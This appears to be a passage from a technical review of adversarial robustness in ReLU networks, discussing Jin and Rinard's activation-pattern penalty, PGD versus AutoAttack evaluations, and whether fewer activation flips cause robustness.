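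### Penalising a change of pattern

Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, came closest to penalising flips directly. For each training image x, they choose a random perturbation ρ whose entries are all +ε or −ε, and run the network on x + ρ and x − ρ. The Hamming distance between the two activation patterns changes only in jumps and provides no useful gradient. They therefore replace each unit's contribution with

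|tanh(αz) − tanh(αz′)|, with α = 8,

where z and z′ are its pre-activations for the two copies. As α grows, this approaches twice the Hamming distance.

At α = 8, however, the penalty is quite different from a flip count. A unit that flips by moving from −0.01 to 0.01 contributes 0.16, while one that moves from 0.02 to 0.08 contributes 0.41 without flipping. An equally large move from 1.02 to 1.08 contributes almost nothing. The penalty therefore also discourages units near zero from responding strongly to the perturbation, even if they don't flip.

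Comparing opposite corners can also miss flips between them. Jin and Rinard argue that if any two inputs in a set differ by at most c flips, the same limit holds for every point between them. This is true when c is zero, but it can fail when c is larger because a unit can flip and flip back between the corners, as in the three-unit network from the beginning.

Jin and Rinard combined the penalty with a second penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for the two copies. They also tested each penalty alone in an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, attacking it with PGD using 20 steps, 10 restarts and a budget of 8/255. The last column is calculated from the other two.

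| Penalty | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Correctly classified images that survive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 34.7% | 20.1% | 58% |
| Patterns only | 90.2% | 24.9% | 28% |
| Both | 70.0% | 40.5% | 58% |

Penalising both outputs and patterns doubled the robust accuracy achieved by penalising outputs alone, because the network classified twice as many clean images correctly. The share of those images that were still classified correctly under PGD was 58% with or without the pattern penalty. The pattern penalty therefore seems to have made the network more accurate rather than more stable, although the images that the weaker network classified correctly may have been unusually easy.

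The pattern penalty alone is more interesting for the question of cause, because the network kept clean accuracy above 90% and still classified a quarter of all images correctly under PGD. PGD is the only attack for which Jin and Rinard report this network's accuracy. They did run AutoAttack on the network trained with both penalties. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines two versions of PGD with an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary and one that uses no gradients. Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of the network with both penalties fell from 40.5% to 36.9%, so most of its robustness was real.

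The network with only the pattern penalty might have lost much more accuracy under a stronger attack. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) reports that one ResNet-18 with a regularisation defence had an accuracy of 52.8% under PGD but 1.35% under AutoAttack. In the original AutoAttack experiments, one of the attack's two PGD versions, used alone, gave a lower accuracy than the published figure in 45 of 49 cases.

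Jin and Rinard train with random rather than adversarial perturbations. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) describes their method as the only known defence that uses no knowledge of the attack it will face. Using random perturbations keeps training to about three hours on one GPU, but the method never trains on the directions an attacker would choose, which can flip different units than random noise does. Jin and Rinard did not count flips in the trained networks, so it's unclear whether the penalty reduced flips under attack.

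### Whether fewer flips make a network robust

Goodfellow and colleagues easily fooled a purely linear classifier with FGSM, even though it had no ReLUs that could flip. Preventing flips is therefore not enough to make a network robust. It could still help, but this is hard to test because the usual ways of preventing flips also change other things.

The unit with a pre-activation of 0.05 shows the problem. Its absolute weights add up to 3 and it is undecided at a budget of 0.02. We can make it stable in three ways:

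| Change | Interval | State | Largest change in the unit's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | [−0.01, 0.11] | undecided | 0.06 |
| Raise the bias by 0.02 | [0.01, 0.13] | always on | 0.06 |
| Halve the weights and adjust the bias to keep 0.05 | [0.02, 0.08] | always on | 0.03 |
| Lower the bias by 0.12 | [−0.13, −0.01] | always off | 0 |

Raising a unit's bias makes the unit stable but doesn't change how much an attacker can influence it. Halving its weights halves that influence, and turning the unit off removes it. If a network with smaller weights is more robust, the cause could be its weaker response to perturbations rather than the lack of flips.

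Most of the training methods encourage weaker responses. Lee and colleagues penalise each unit's gradient directly. Xiao and colleagues' weight penalty reduces the sum of absolute weights, which sets the width of a first-layer unit's interval. Jin and Rinard's pattern penalty applies to some shifts that cause no flip. In Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein's method, scaling a unit's weights and bias together does not change d_R, but shrinking the weights relative to the bias can increase it. The improvement on traffic signs could therefore come from smaller gradients, even though the networks trained without the region term already had a penalty for closeness to the decision boundary.

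Small weights could also explain why robust networks often have fewer unstable units. Adversarial training favors small weights, as Xiao and colleagues show for linear networks, and small weights make units more stable. In *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), combining PGD training with a penalty on absolute weights gave the fewest activation patterns of all the methods compared when training converged.

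*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) is motivated in part by the link between the local density of linear regions and robustness. It cites earlier experiments in which networks that lost linear regions during training tended to become nearly piecewise constant. Such a network has little slope around most inputs for an attacker to exploit, which would make it robust even if every remaining unit could flip.

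Xiao and colleagues removed most of the unstable units in their MNIST networks, and robustness barely changed. This is the strongest evidence against a large causal effect. But every network they compared was trained on PGD examples, so there was little room for improvement at ε = 0.1. They also counted units that could flip rather than units that did. Sotoudeh and Thakur's PGD-trained MNIST network had more linear pieces than their normally trained one, so robust training doesn't depend on reducing the number of pieces.

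If no unit can flip within the budget, the margin cannot drop by more than L, the largest drop that the clean slope allows, so PGD gains nothing by deviating from the direction that produces that drop. But this stability does not reduce L, which can be larger than the margin. This is why Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein need one term for the region boundary and another for the decision boundary.

A cleaner experiment would vary the number of flips while keeping L and the clean margin the same. Researchers could train pairs of networks with and without a pattern penalty, match them on clean accuracy and on the ratio of L to the margin, and attack both with AutoAttack. They would also need to count the flips caused by each attack and by random noise of the same size. If the network with fewer flips survived more attacks, smaller gradients could no longer explain the difference.
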